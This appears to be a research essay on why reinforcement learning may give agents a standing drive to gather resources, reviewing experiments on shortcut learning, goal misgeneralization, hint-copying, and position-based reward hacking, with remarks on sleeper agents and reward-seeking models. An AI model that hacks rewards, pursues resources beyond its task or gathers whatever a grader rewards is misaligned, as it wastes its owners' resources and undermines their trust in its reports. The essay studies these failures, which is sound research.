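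However, more data did not always lead to a better rule. When the images also carried small watermarks that were highly predictive in training, networks with enough data stopped relying on the digit's shape and memorized the watermarks. Similarly, an agent with enough training might learn to leave keys alone only when it detects some incidental feature of the rooms where fetching them was penalized, and go back to fetching them everywhere else.

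Ease of use can even outweigh reliability. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicted the answer and how available it was, meaning how easily a network could extract it. Nonlinear networks relied on the more available features more than was statistically justified, and sometimes preferred them to features that predicted better. So a network may neglect a cue that an ideal learner would find worth the effort, and rely instead on one that is easier to extract.

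### Copying hints on an arithmetic test

Soubki and colleagues tested a simple habit against a cue that was hard to compute. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt included a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control group trained without hints. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, so agreeing with the user brought no reward in itself.

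Each run had 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions and sampled eight replies to each, for 12,800 replies per run. Each condition had three runs, and the underlying questions were the same across conditions.

Soubki and colleagues measured the influence of hints by giving two different wrong hints for each of 512 fixed questions. They counted how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint pointed to it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option when the hint pointed to another wrong one. A model that copies every hint scores 1, and one that ignores hints scores 0, even if it always answers "A".

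| Hints correct in training | Copying minus random guessing | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −15 points | near zero |
| 25% | 0 | near zero |
| 50% | +25 points | followed almost every time |
| 75% | +50 points | followed almost every time |
| 90% | +65 points | followed almost every time |

The middle column shows the contingency of copying for a model that would otherwise guess, averaged over right and wrong hints. It predicts the results well. The control runs without hints also ended near zero, and the Price-equation estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes in every condition.

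The two-context model predicts this pattern for an agent with no usable cue. Relative to guessing, copying a right hint gains 0.75 and copying a wrong one loses 0.25, so the break-even point is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25), or 75% wrong hints. If fewer than 75% of hints are wrong, the agent should learn to copy every hint. In the 50% condition, the models learned to copy even though half of all the training questions penalized it, so the rarity of wrong hints cannot explain the copying.

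The match is loose, though, because no condition lies between 25% and 50%. A model that could answer 40% of the questions on its own would break even when hints are right 40% of the time, and it would produce the same table. In the 10% condition, avoiding the suggested option and guessing among the other three would be right 30% of the time and give an influence score of about −0.33. But the models ended near zero, so 100 updates were apparently too few to learn this small improvement.

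### Why the models did not solve the sum

Every question contained a perfect cue to whether the hint was correct, because a model could work out the answer and check the hint against it. A model that did this would no longer need the hint. In the 50% condition, solving every sum would have earned twice as much reward as copying the hint.

The obvious explanation is that the models had almost no room to do it. The prompt asked for a single letter inside a pair of tags, and the software cut off replies after 16 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A very small model therefore had to do a two-step calculation internally before it wrote its answer. The wrong options were all within 20 of the right one, so a rough estimate would not help much. A person could sometimes pick the right option by working out only the last digit (in the example above the answer is 348, and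 no other option ends in 8), but even that takes two steps. Copying a letter from the prompt takes only one step, which is the same for every question.

The training method probably also made the habit hard to unlearn. Once nearly every reply copies the hint, most groups of eight replies earn identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. Replies that solve the sum are then too rare for training to strengthen that behavior much.

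The test of the useless key does not clearly show that these models acquired a standing drive to follow hints, because they probably could not tell when a hint was useless. The experiment does show that an accurate reward and frequent penalties do not produce a conditional skill when the learner cannot use the cue. That result does not depend on anything specific to hints, so it should hold for gathering too. But the problem may arise less often with gathering. Copying a hint takes one step and no extra effort, while gathering usually takes time, and a more capable model with room to reason could often work out whether it needs more money. A useful follow-up would keep the same model and questions but mark the wrong hints with a distinctive word, or allow longer replies, to test whether the copying stops.

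Some evidence suggests that models with room to reason can work out the right answer and still follow a learned shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics questions where the right answer was always option A. They then shuffled the options. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% for the same model trained with shuffled options. Many models worked out the right answer in writing but still chose A. One model correctly calculated that the difference in price between two juice boxes was $2, which was option D, but answered A. An AI judge found this mismatch in about 66% of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, although a stricter numerical check found it in 19%.

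So a model can compute the cue, write it down, and still not use it. But "always choose A" never lost any reward in training, so using the calculation to choose would have earned nothing extra. The models also practised giving only a letter at first, then answering before reasoning, and reasoned before answering only in the last stage. The habit of choosing A could have formed before they had any written reasoning to base an answer on.

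Mishra and colleagues then trained the same models for 200 more steps on shuffled options, so always choosing A now lost reward. The judge's figure for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 66% to under 1%. For the 1.5B model it fell from 43% to 25%, and in two of three runs the model still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. The larger Qwen models had mostly not adopted the shortcut in the first place, but Llama 3.1-8B largely had, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. For models that already compute the cue, adding contexts where the habit fails often corrects it quickly, but the correction may not extend far beyond those contexts.

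### Generalists, conditional policies and churn

So far the contexts have mostly been mixed together throughout training. For training that alternates between objectives, the taxonomy in *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* looks like this:

| | Regimes easy to distinguish | Regimes hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Much shared structure | Ecological generalist | Ecological generalist |
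| Little shared structure | Conditional policy | Strategy churn |

An ecological generalist is a single mechanism that works in every regime. A conditional policy is a set of specialists with a thin routing layer that selects among them. In strategy churn, each phase of training partly overwrites the last, and the model never settles on one strategy.

If gathering is rewarded in every regime, the regimes do not conflict, and training will probably produce a generalist that gathers. According to the post, agents trained across many reinforcement-learning environments will face strong pressure of this kind to accumulate resources, though supervised training on examples might counteract it. If some regimes penalize gathering, the model can learn to gather in some regimes and hold back in others, provided a cue distinguishes them. Without a cue, the model's policy will probably keep changing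 as training moves between regimes, whereas mixing the regimes thoroughly would let it settle on a single policy.

One commenter doubted that a conditional policy is a distinct kind of structure, because a router with specialists beneath it is also a single structure that works everywhere and so seems to meet the definition of a generalist. The author largely agreed, saying that all three types are generalist strategies in some sense and can nest inside one another. On this account, a conditional policy conditions on features of the environment, while churn conditions on the time step. The author gave the example of a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, which fits either description. It is similarly hard to tell a drive with an exception from a skill with a trigger.

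The commenter also asked why training would ever build the router. If a model trains on regime A and then switches to regime B for good, the A specialist is always right before the switch and the B specialist after it, so the model never needs to choose between them. Training would reward keeping both and learning when to use each only if the regimes overlapped or switched repeatedly. The author agreed, and had in mind developers who alternate between supervised and reinforcement learning.

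This objection seems right about incentives, but a partial gate can form without an incentive. Suppose that in the two-context model an agent has trained only in ordinary contexts, reaching *w* = 3 and *v* = 0, so it gathers 95% of the time everywhere. It then trains only in costly contexts. Each update lowers *w* and *v* by the same amount, and once both have fallen by 2.5, the agent gathers 12% of the time in costly contexts and 62% in ordinary ones. The cue's weight, *v*, accounts for half of the drop in *w* + *v*. But because the new phase includes no ordinary contexts, the 62% will keep falling for as long as the phase lasts.

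Another commenter had co-written *Temporal Task Diversity* (Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that tests part of the taxonomy. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict numbers from a few examples of a linear relationship, and changed the set of relationships during training. When the set changed slowly, the networks specialized in the current relationships and kept updating as these drifted, which resembles churn. When it changed faster, they tended to learn a general method that also worked on relationships they had never seen. With 32 relationships at a time, the shift came between the second- and third-slowest of five rates of change, counting no change as the slowest.

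The authors could not determine why faster change had this effect. The network may encounter more relationships within its recent memory, or training may keep reinforcing whatever remains useful while specialized knowledge has to be relearned. The experiment also did not vary how easily the network could distinguish one regime from another, so it did not test when a conditional policy would appear.

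Its general method does lend some support to the first commenter's doubt. Although the method is a single mechanism, its predictions depend entirely on the context, because it estimates the current relationship from the examples in the prompt. An agent that worked out from its goal and surroundings whether more resources would help would be general in the same sense. It would gather only where gathering helped, without needing a separate exception for each context where gathering does harm, and it could hold back in situations its training never included.

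## How do the size of the gain and the variety of training weigh against the losses?

An agent that can work out whether it needs more resources may still have no reason to act on the answer. If there is no penalty for picking up spare keys, an agent that takes every key scores the same as one that takes only the keys it needs.

### Gathering that costs nothing

Suppose fetching a key takes no time. In a bare room, fetching and walking on then both net 0, so both have an advantage of zero, and training in bare rooms doesn't change how the agent behaves there. In the two-context model, this adds a third kind of context, where gathering neither gains nor loses anything. This context contributes nothing to the gradient of *w* or *v*, so the agent's behaviour in it depends only on what it learned elsewhere. If no cue distinguishes these contexts from ordinary ones, the agent gathers in them with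 probability σ(*w*), which is 96% after the 615 updates in the earlier table.

A costless habit can also grow without any help from other contexts, through the effect that Geodesic found when two actions earn the same reward. Let the agent do a task after gathering supplies, do the task directly, or fail, and let both kinds of success earn 1. Both then have an advantage of 1 − *R*, where *R* is the average reward. Since updates also scale with an action's probability, the gap between the two parameters changes at the rate

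(1 − *R*) × (*g* − *n*)

where *g* is the probability of gathering first and *n* the probability of doing the task directly. If *g* starts out larger, the gap widens for as long as the agent still fails sometimes.

For example, say the agent begins by gathering first on 20% of attempts, doing the task directly on 10% and failing on 70%. If it follows the exact gradient until it fails on only 1% of attempts, it will gather first on 92% and do the task directly on 7%. Gathering began twice as likely as the direct route and finished 14 times as likely, although both earned the same reward. After that, almost no advantage is left to drive further change, so the habit stays where it is.

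Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so chance affects the result. When Geodesic started its simulations with the two good actions equally likely, different runs drifted towards different actions, depending on which one they happened to sample early on. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the spread. Training the same agent twice could therefore produce a habitual gatherer in one run but not the other. To check for such effects in language models, Geodesic suggests giving a model a harmless quirk before reinforcement learning, such as referring to bugs in code as goblins, and seeing whether the quirk survives.

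Losses matter here only if they lower the reward. An agent that reserves ten times the computing power it needs may be expensive for its owner, but if the reward depends only on the finished task, reserving less earns no more reward. Rewards often depend only on the finished task, so gathering that doesn't lower the reward is probably common.

### Large gains can drown out a loss

The sizes of the gain and the loss matter once gathering reduces reward in some contexts. For an agent with no usable cue, they determine the break-even share of those contexts. In the two-context model, the size of the gain is also very important for an agent with a cue, even though that agent can have the gain without the loss.

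In the earlier example, gathering loses 1 point in 5% of contexts. Suppose the gain in ordinary contexts rises from 0.2 to 2, while the loss and the cue stay the same. After 615 updates, the agent gathers about 99.9% of the time in the contexts where gathering loses a point, compared with 10% when the gain was 0.2. The larger gain strengthens the shared tendency to gather so quickly that gathering becomes almost certain in every context before the agent can learn the exception. By then the agent so rarely holds back that it learns almost nothing from the penalty. In practice, developers often add a bonus for randomness, which keeps the agent trying alternatives and would soften this effect.

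GRPO, the method for language models that compares several answers to the same prompt, changes the role of size. Besides subtracting the group's average reward, the standard version divides by the spread of rewards within the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to a prompt, each worth 1 point, but gathers extra resources in four of them and pays a charge for it.

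| Charge for gathering | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |

A charge of 0.01 discourages gathering exactly as much as a charge fifty times larger. In general, if a fraction *q* of the answers involve gathering, and nothing else affects the reward, the advantage of gathering is −√((1 − *q*)/*q*), whatever the charge. (With no charge at all, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the result is 0.)

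This can help developers, since even a tiny penalty for extra resources would make training discourage, at full strength, a habit it would otherwise leave unchanged. But the same applies to gains. If gathering improves an answer's score by 0.01, training reinforces it as strongly as if it had doubled the score. A very large loss also counts for no more than a small one, so a developer who responds to harmful gathering by making the penalty ten times larger may see no change.

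In the two-context model, dividing by the spread removes *a* and *k* from the calculation, so an agent with no cue learns to gather everywhere if fewer than half of its contexts are costly. For the rooms with keys, this lowers the break-even share from 70% to 50%, which makes a standing drive less likely. When *a* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, it raises the break-even share from 17% to 50%, which makes one more likely. An agent with a cue also does worse in that second example. If costly contexts make up 5% of training, it gathers in more than 99% of them after 615 updates. Without the division, the gate formed only because each loss was five times as large as each gain.

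The cancellation is exact only when gathering is the only reason rewards differ. Suppose the model gets half of its answers wrong, whether or not it gathers, and wrong answers earn nothing before the charge. The standard deviation is then about 0.5, and with a charge of 0.01 the average advantage of answers that involve gathering is −0.01, a hundredth of what it was when every answer was correct. Small charges therefore have their greatest effect on tasks the model has already mastered. On hard tasks, most of the variation in reward comes from success and failure, so a small charge has little effect and a larger one has more.

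Geodesic used a related method that omits the division but is otherwise equivalent to GRPO if it makes one update per batch. Geodesic expects similar dynamics from GRPO itself.

### Losses that arrive late

Gathering resources often brings an immediate gain and a much later loss. Many algorithms discount delayed rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *n* steps later by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose taking a resource earns 1 point now and loses 5 points 100 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the loss counts as 1.8 points, so training discourages taking the resource. With γ = 0.97, the loss counts as 0.24 points, so training encourages it. If the episode ends before the loss arrives, the loss doesn't count.

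In an older experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a small agent to earn reward by chopping trees in a simple grid world. The agent learned continuously and its world never reset, so its earlier choices kept affecting it. Each chop removed a tree, and new trees grew faster when more trees were left. With no trees left, the regrowth rate was tiny but above zero. The best policy was to chop less when trees were scarce.

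At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually about ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose. It kept chopping when only one to three trees remained, and in most of the 256 parallel copies of the world it cut down every tree. It then received almost no reward for a long time.

The agent eventually recovered. It first learned to stop seeking out trees when only one to three were left, and both the number of trees and the reward began to rise again. By the end, it sought out trees eagerly only when there were seven or more, and its worlds usually held six to nine. Below seven, it behaved roughly like a random agent, which still chops a tree now and then. This is a conditional skill that depends on the number of trees.

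The agent could always see every tree, so it had the cue it needed, but its early training gave it no reason to use that cue. While it was bad at chopping, trees were never scarce, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Shah and colleagues point out that its behaviour up to that stage was consistent with a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible.

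As in the two-context model, gathering spread too far before training curbed it. Here, though, the share of contexts where gathering caused losses was not fixed, and it was close to zero until the agent became skilled enough to create them. A developer who checked the agent when its reward first peaked would have found a successful forager with no record of losses.

The recovery also depended on the trees growing back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still drove the trees to extinction and then had no way to recover. Trial and error can correct a delayed loss only if the learner, or another copy of it, gets to try again.

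### A general habit against many local skills

The variety of training affects the competition that *Physics of RL* models between reward-seeking, the general habit of reasoning about how to get reward, and skills local to each environment. In each environment, the agent uses the general habit on a fraction *h* of its attempts and a local skill on the rest, so its expected reward is

*h* × *G* + (1 − *h*) × *S*

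where *G* is the average reward of attempts that use the habit and *S* the average reward of attempts that do not. The model tracks:

- the skill gap, *G* − *S*
- learnability, which is how quickly *G* and *S* improve with practice
- transfer, which is how much of a change in one environment carries over to the others, with separate values for the habit itself and for each skill.

At the start *h* is very small, so the agent spends nearly all its attempts practising the local skill, and *S* rises while the habit hardly grows. The two skills have the same ceiling, so if *S* reaches it first, the gap closes and the habit may stay rare. In a single environment, the habit wins if it starts with a positive skill gap and the local skill is not too quick to learn. It can also win without an initial gap if *G* improves fast enough to overtake *S*.

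Training in more environments favors the habit if the habit transfers between them and local skills do not. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the habit transfers completely, local skills do not transfer at all, and *M* environments have the same skill gap *D*, which shrinks as local skills improve.

1. Each environment pushes the habit's parameter up by *h*(1 − *h*) × *D*, the same form as the push on key-fetching. With full transfer and small *h*, the total push is about *M* × *h* × *D*.
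2. When *h* is small, it grows at *h* times this rate, or *M* × *h*² × *D*.
3. Adding up the growth over time gives 1/*h*₀ − 1/*h* = *M* × *Q*, where *h*₀ is the starting value and *Q* is the total of *D* from the start of training until the gap closes.
4. The habit takes off if *M* × *Q* is greater than 1/*h*₀, which means that *M* must exceed 1/(*h*₀ × *Q*).

If *Q* is 5, a habit that begins on 1% of attempts needs 20 environments to take off, and one that begins on 0.1% needs 200. *Physics of RL* also found in its fuller model that the rarer a habit is at first, the more varied training has to be before the habit dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

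The post also includes a less uniform version, with environments scattered at random through an abstract space and more transfer between neighbours than between distant pairs. Starting skills and learning speeds varied between environments. The pattern held in all three arrangements compared, provided that the habit was better on average than local skills and transferred at least as well.

The author warns against taking the model's details seriously. In the model, every attempt is either fully reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all, the habit is a single number in each environment, and transfer from different environments adds up. Practising local skills is also assumed not to improve the general one. To test the model, the author proposes training language models in which researchers can measure or set the skill gap, then checking whether a wider range of environments lets a weaker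 initial habit win.

In the comments, one reader wanted the model to include how hard skills are to acquire. If a general habit transfers very well, training should produce it however rare it was at first, because one general skill is easier to learn than many local ones. But if the habit works only by relying on the local skill in each environment, there is no reason for training to produce both. The reader noted that arithmetic also generalizes well and is not reward-seeking.

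The cost objection is important for gathering, which nearly always relies on a local skill. A key is worthless to an agent that cannot open a chest. But the local skill also relies on gathering, since an agent that is good at opening chests still needs the key. A variant in one of the post's footnotes seems closer to this case. In it, the general route earns more as local skills improve, but not the other way round, and the author expects this to make the general habit easier to reach.

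Another commenter liked the idea of learnability but was unsure which side it favours. Thinking explicitly about reward might help a model discover good strategies and carry them from task to task, but narrower drives could quite plausibly make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. The same applies to gathering resources, since the goal "get more resources" gives a model little help with a particular puzzle, while "find the yellow key" may be all the guidance it needs.

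A third commenter argued that the model's two categories combine separate questions, such as whether the agent plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it could influence. Gathering is similarly ambiguous. A reflex of picking up coins and a plan to acquire money would both count as the general habit, but only the plan could carry over to a task with no coins.

### Does variety favour gathering?

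In December 2026 Apollo Research, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published Trait Selection Decomposition, the framework mentioned earlier for measuring training pressures. The aim is to find which pressure is spreading an unwanted trait and intervene there. For gathering, it would help to know whether the habit was growing because it was rewarded in a given context or because updates from other contexts were carrying over. A penalty for acquiring resources might fix the first problem, while the second may call for a clearer cue.

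The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The team verified the framework in experiments across training pipelines and models.

The fixed amount of compute matters because adding environments leaves less practice for each one. Going from 10 environments to 100 gives each a tenth as many attempts, so local skills improve a tenth as fast, while a habit that the agent uses everywhere gets as much practice as before. In the calculation above, the skill gap lasts ten times as long, which helps the habit as much as making the push ten times as strong.

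Reward-seeking fits this prediction almost by definition, because an agent that correctly works out what earns reward, and does it, will do well in every training environment. *Physics of RL* adds that the model must be intelligent enough and able to infer what the reward is, and that training must not penalize the time it spends thinking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that are all maximally fit, meaning that training selects for them at least as strongly as for any other motivation. It also stresses that such motivations are far from certain to arise.

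A standing drive to gather is not maximally fit if training includes even one kind of context where gathering loses reward and the agent could have held back. It can still spread if it helps in a large enough part of training, and much of *Physics of RL* also applies to this case. *G* − *S* is then positive in some environments and negative in others, and with full transfer only the total matters. But adding more environments in the same proportions increases the gains and losses by the same factor. Variety therefore can't turn an average loss into a gain, though it can help a drive that already raises reward on average to outgrow local skills.

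*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* sets a stricter standard. It predicts that models will favour circuits that are simple and useful across all training distributions. "Gather" is simple, but it isn't useful in all of them.

Variety may also teach the agent to stop gathering where it causes a loss, depending on what those harmful contexts have in common. In the two-context model, one cue marked all of them. Suppose instead that the same 5% of training is split among ten kinds of harmful context, each with its own cue. The agent then has to learn ten separate exceptions, each with a tenth of the practice, while the shared tendency to gather gets as much practice as before. With a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 1, the agent gathers in 98% of harmful contexts after 615 updates, compared with 10% when they shared a cue. That figure would begin to fall only after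 millions more updates.

So this kind of variety makes a standing drive more likely, because the exceptions are local skills and training favours the general habit over local skills. But if all ten kinds of context share a feature that the network can easily detect, such as an instruction that sets a spending limit, the exception is as general as the habit and variety doesn't weaken it.

Working out from the task whether gathering would help is also a general strategy that works in every environment, so the prediction about variety should favour it over the unconditional habit. But in the running example it earns only 0.05 points more per context (0.19 against 0.14), so a little extra time or effort would cancel its advantage. It may also be rare at the start of training, especially in a small model, and the rarer it is, the more variety it needs.

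A capable language model may reason more often from the start about whether gathering helps with the task. But this is close to reasoning about whether gathering earns reward, and training cannot separate the two when they lead to the same action. *Physics of RL* reports that reward-seeking reasoning has already emerged in practice without anyone training for it. A model that reasons this way would leave a useless key alone and would gather whatever it expected the grader to reward.

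## How rare can the costly contexts be before training misses them?

Training can teach an agent to leave useless keys alone only if some of the training rooms contain them. Researchers have tested what happens when there are no such rooms, and then how many are enough for the agent to learn this.

### Training without useless keys

Matthew Barnett suggested the original keys-and-chests game in 2019. An agent moves around a maze, picks up any key it walks over, and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. During training, chests far outnumber keys, so an agent heading for the next key nearly always passes a chest on the way. Collecting as many keys as possible therefore scores about as well as trying to open chests. In the test, keys far outnumber chests, so an agent that pursues keys for their own sake will spend its time collecting them and earn little.

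One reader expected an agent that could see the whole maze to pass the test, because "go to the nearest key, then the nearest chest" works in training and would keep working. If the agent saw only the squares around it, grabbing every visible key would be the best training policy, and that habit would be more likely to carry over. Another reader questioned whether collecting keys would show that the agent was searching for ways to reach a goal, since a simple reflex could do the same. A third saw no need to settle that question, because the risk arises whenever an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but its intended objective doesn't.

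*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) adapted the game from an existing video game. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

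This agent fails the useless-key test, but we can infer little from this about how strong its drive was. Collecting extra keys only took time, and with a discount factor of 0.999, reaching a chest 20 steps late made it worth just 2% less, a loss that even a weak drive could outweigh. The agent missed every remaining chest when it chased the inventory icons, but it had probably mistaken them for real keys.

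Langosco and colleagues typically trained the agent on 100,000 levels, each with its own layout. That variety taught the agent to get around unfamiliar mazes, but it could not teach the agent when to stop collecting keys, because collecting them was useful in nearly every level.

### Moving a few of the coins

Langosco and colleagues also studied CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

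They then trained other agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin missed it less often than an agent unable to see coins would have. Training had apparently given it a weak tendency to go for the coin, which levels with randomly placed coins could strengthen.

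In the same experiments, nothing in training corrected the value that the CoinRun agent's critic had stored for the end of the level. The critic's estimates were much higher there than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor had learned something different from the critic. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before it. Correcting the critic therefore might not have corrected the behaviour.

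A third experiment suggests that training can miss even common exceptions if following the heuristic in those cases does little harm. A mouse had to find cheese placed somewhere within a region around the top right corner of a maze. With a larger region, the corner was more often the wrong place to go, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. When the cheese is close to the corner, going to the corner first adds only a short detour.

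### How much failure an optimizer can overlook

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training can miss such exceptions. They compare a true goal, such as opening chests, with a substitute goal, such as collecting keys. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the substitute goal falls short of the best true score by more than a chosen amount, *C*. A bare room with a key is distinguishing, and so is any other context where gathering lowers reward by more than *C*.

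Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the theory assumes it finds a policy whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best. Scores run from 0 to 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share *p* of training and a larger share *u* of later use, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. By Theorem 1, if *p* is no larger than ε, some policy within the tolerance pursues the substitute goal in later use and falls short of the best true score there by more than *u* × *C*.

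The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Let the policy pursue the substitute goal in every level, and in distinguishing levels let it do so in a way that loses more than *C*.
2. In non-distinguishing training levels, it loses nothing, by definition.
3. In distinguishing training levels, it loses at most 1, because scores run from 0 to 1. Its average loss is therefore at most *p*, which is within the tolerance.
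4. In later use, it loses more than *C* in a share *u* of levels, so its average loss there exceeds *u* × *C*.

Suppose that 1% of training levels and 90% of later levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and *C* is 0.8. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but more than 0.72 in later use.

Raising *p* to 10% would rule this policy out, because it would then lose more than 0.08 in training. But it would not rule out a policy that failed completely in a fifth of the distinguishing levels and did well in the rest, which would lose only 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that some trained agents similarly went to the cheese in most parts of a maze but missed it in others.

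The earlier break-even calculation assumed an agent with no usable cue. In the theorem, the policy can see everything about the level, so it could act correctly, but doing so would improve the training objective too little for training to produce that behavior.

Theorem 1 proves only that a bad policy can be within the tolerance, and it doesn't give the probability that training will find one. A policy that pursues the true goal everywhere is also within the tolerance, as is one that makes occasional mistakes in ordinary levels and none in distinguishing ones. Which of these policies training finds depends on what the network learns most easily, which the theorem leaves out by design. Developers also can't look up the tolerance, because it is the gap between the trained policy's performance and the best possible performance, which they seldom know.

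### From one level in 100,000 to one in ten

To see what training does in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid mazes:

- **Cheese in the corner:** the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and anywhere in distinguishing ones. The substitute goal is to reach the corner.
- **Cheese on a dish:** the cheese and a dish share a square in ordinary levels and have separate positions in distinguishing ones. The substitute goal is to reach the dish, which ends the episode.
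- **Keys and chests:** ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests. The substitute goal is to collect keys as well as chests.

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents failed in "cheese in the corner" and "keys and chests" until the share reached about 10%. In "cheese on a dish", about 1% was enough.

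The failing agents were competent. They scored well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried surplus keys. The keys-and-chests agents failed even though they saw the entire maze and their own inventory, which Barnett's reader had expected to prevent the failure.

By most standards, each agent got a lot of practice with the exceptions, but it was not enough. Training in keys and chests lasted 400 million steps, and an episode lasted at most 128 steps, so each agent played at least 3 million episodes. At a share of 1%, at least 31,000 of those episodes had surplus keys.

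### Why the thresholds differ

The threshold in keys and chests is probably high partly because the agent loses little reward by collecting surplus keys. The discount factor was again 0.999, so an agent that takes 50 steps to collect surplus keys before opening three chests loses about 5% of its reward, unless it runs out of time. An agent that takes the dish instead of the cheese loses all of its reward. If the threshold depends on the average loss, levels where the agent loses 5% have to be 20 times as common as levels where it loses everything to have the same effect.

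The size of the loss can't explain the result in "cheese in the corner", where a mouse that waits in the corner also gets nothing. A more likely explanation is how much the agent still has to learn. In ordinary corner levels, the mouse can succeed without looking for the cheese, because the destination never changes. In "cheese on a dish", the destination changes from level to level, so the mouse must learn to find an object and go to it. It then only has to learn from the distinguishing levels which of two objects to follow.

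The prominence of the substitute goal also matters. The agents received each maze as a stack of grids showing where each type of object was. In the main experiment, the dish had six identical grids and the cheese had only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Adding copies made it much more likely to fail, so the 1% figure depends partly on the number of dish grids.

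Longer training helped a little. In cheese on a dish, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped failing when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. Further training helped less at lower shares, where ordinary training still fell well short of preventing the failure even after 1.5 billion steps. Training for 7.5 times as long gives an agent 7.5 times as many rare levels, which doesn't make up for a tenfold drop in their share.

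The two-context model shows how steep this trade-off can be. With the same gain of 0.2 and loss of 1 as before, the point at which gathering in costly contexts starts to fall depends heavily on how common those contexts are:

| Share of costly contexts | Update at which gathering there peaks | Gathering there at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (it falls from the start) | 50% |
| 5% | 95 | 73% |
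| 2% | about 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | tens of millions | almost 100% |

Different gains and losses would change these numbers, and a bonus for randomness, which the maze experiments included, would make them less extreme. But the pattern should be similar, because rarer losses, like larger gains, let gathering become nearly certain before the exception has developed.

Image classifiers seem better at learning from rare examples, at least during training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added a small pattern to extremely few of the 50,000 or more training images, and the networks still learned to associate the pattern strongly with a label. Networks might also learn from a rare costly context if its cue is equally distinctive.

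Part of the difference may be that a confident mistake gets a strong correction in a classifier but a weak one in a reinforcement learning agent. A classifier is given the right answer for every image, whatever it guessed. With the usual training objective, the push towards that answer is proportional to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability the network assigns to that answer. If *q* is 1%, this factor is 0.99. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is *q*(1 − *q*), or about 0.01.

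Classifiers that learn to get rare exceptions right in training may still rely on the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained image classifiers on data in which a misleading feature usually matched the right answer. The classifiers often classified the exceptions in the training set perfectly but did poorly on new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) links this gap to memorization. An agent could likewise memorize the costly contexts it was trained on and still gather in new ones, so a developer should test it in costly contexts it has never seen.

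### Making the rare levels common

If distinguishing levels are too rare, a developer can try to show the agent more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that does not require anyone to identify those levels in advance. It relies on regret, which is the best possible score in a level minus the policy's score:

*G*(policy, level) = best score in the level − policy's score in the level

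Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimizes regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, under the worst possible mix. In effect, an adversary picks the levels where that gap is largest, and the agent trains on those.

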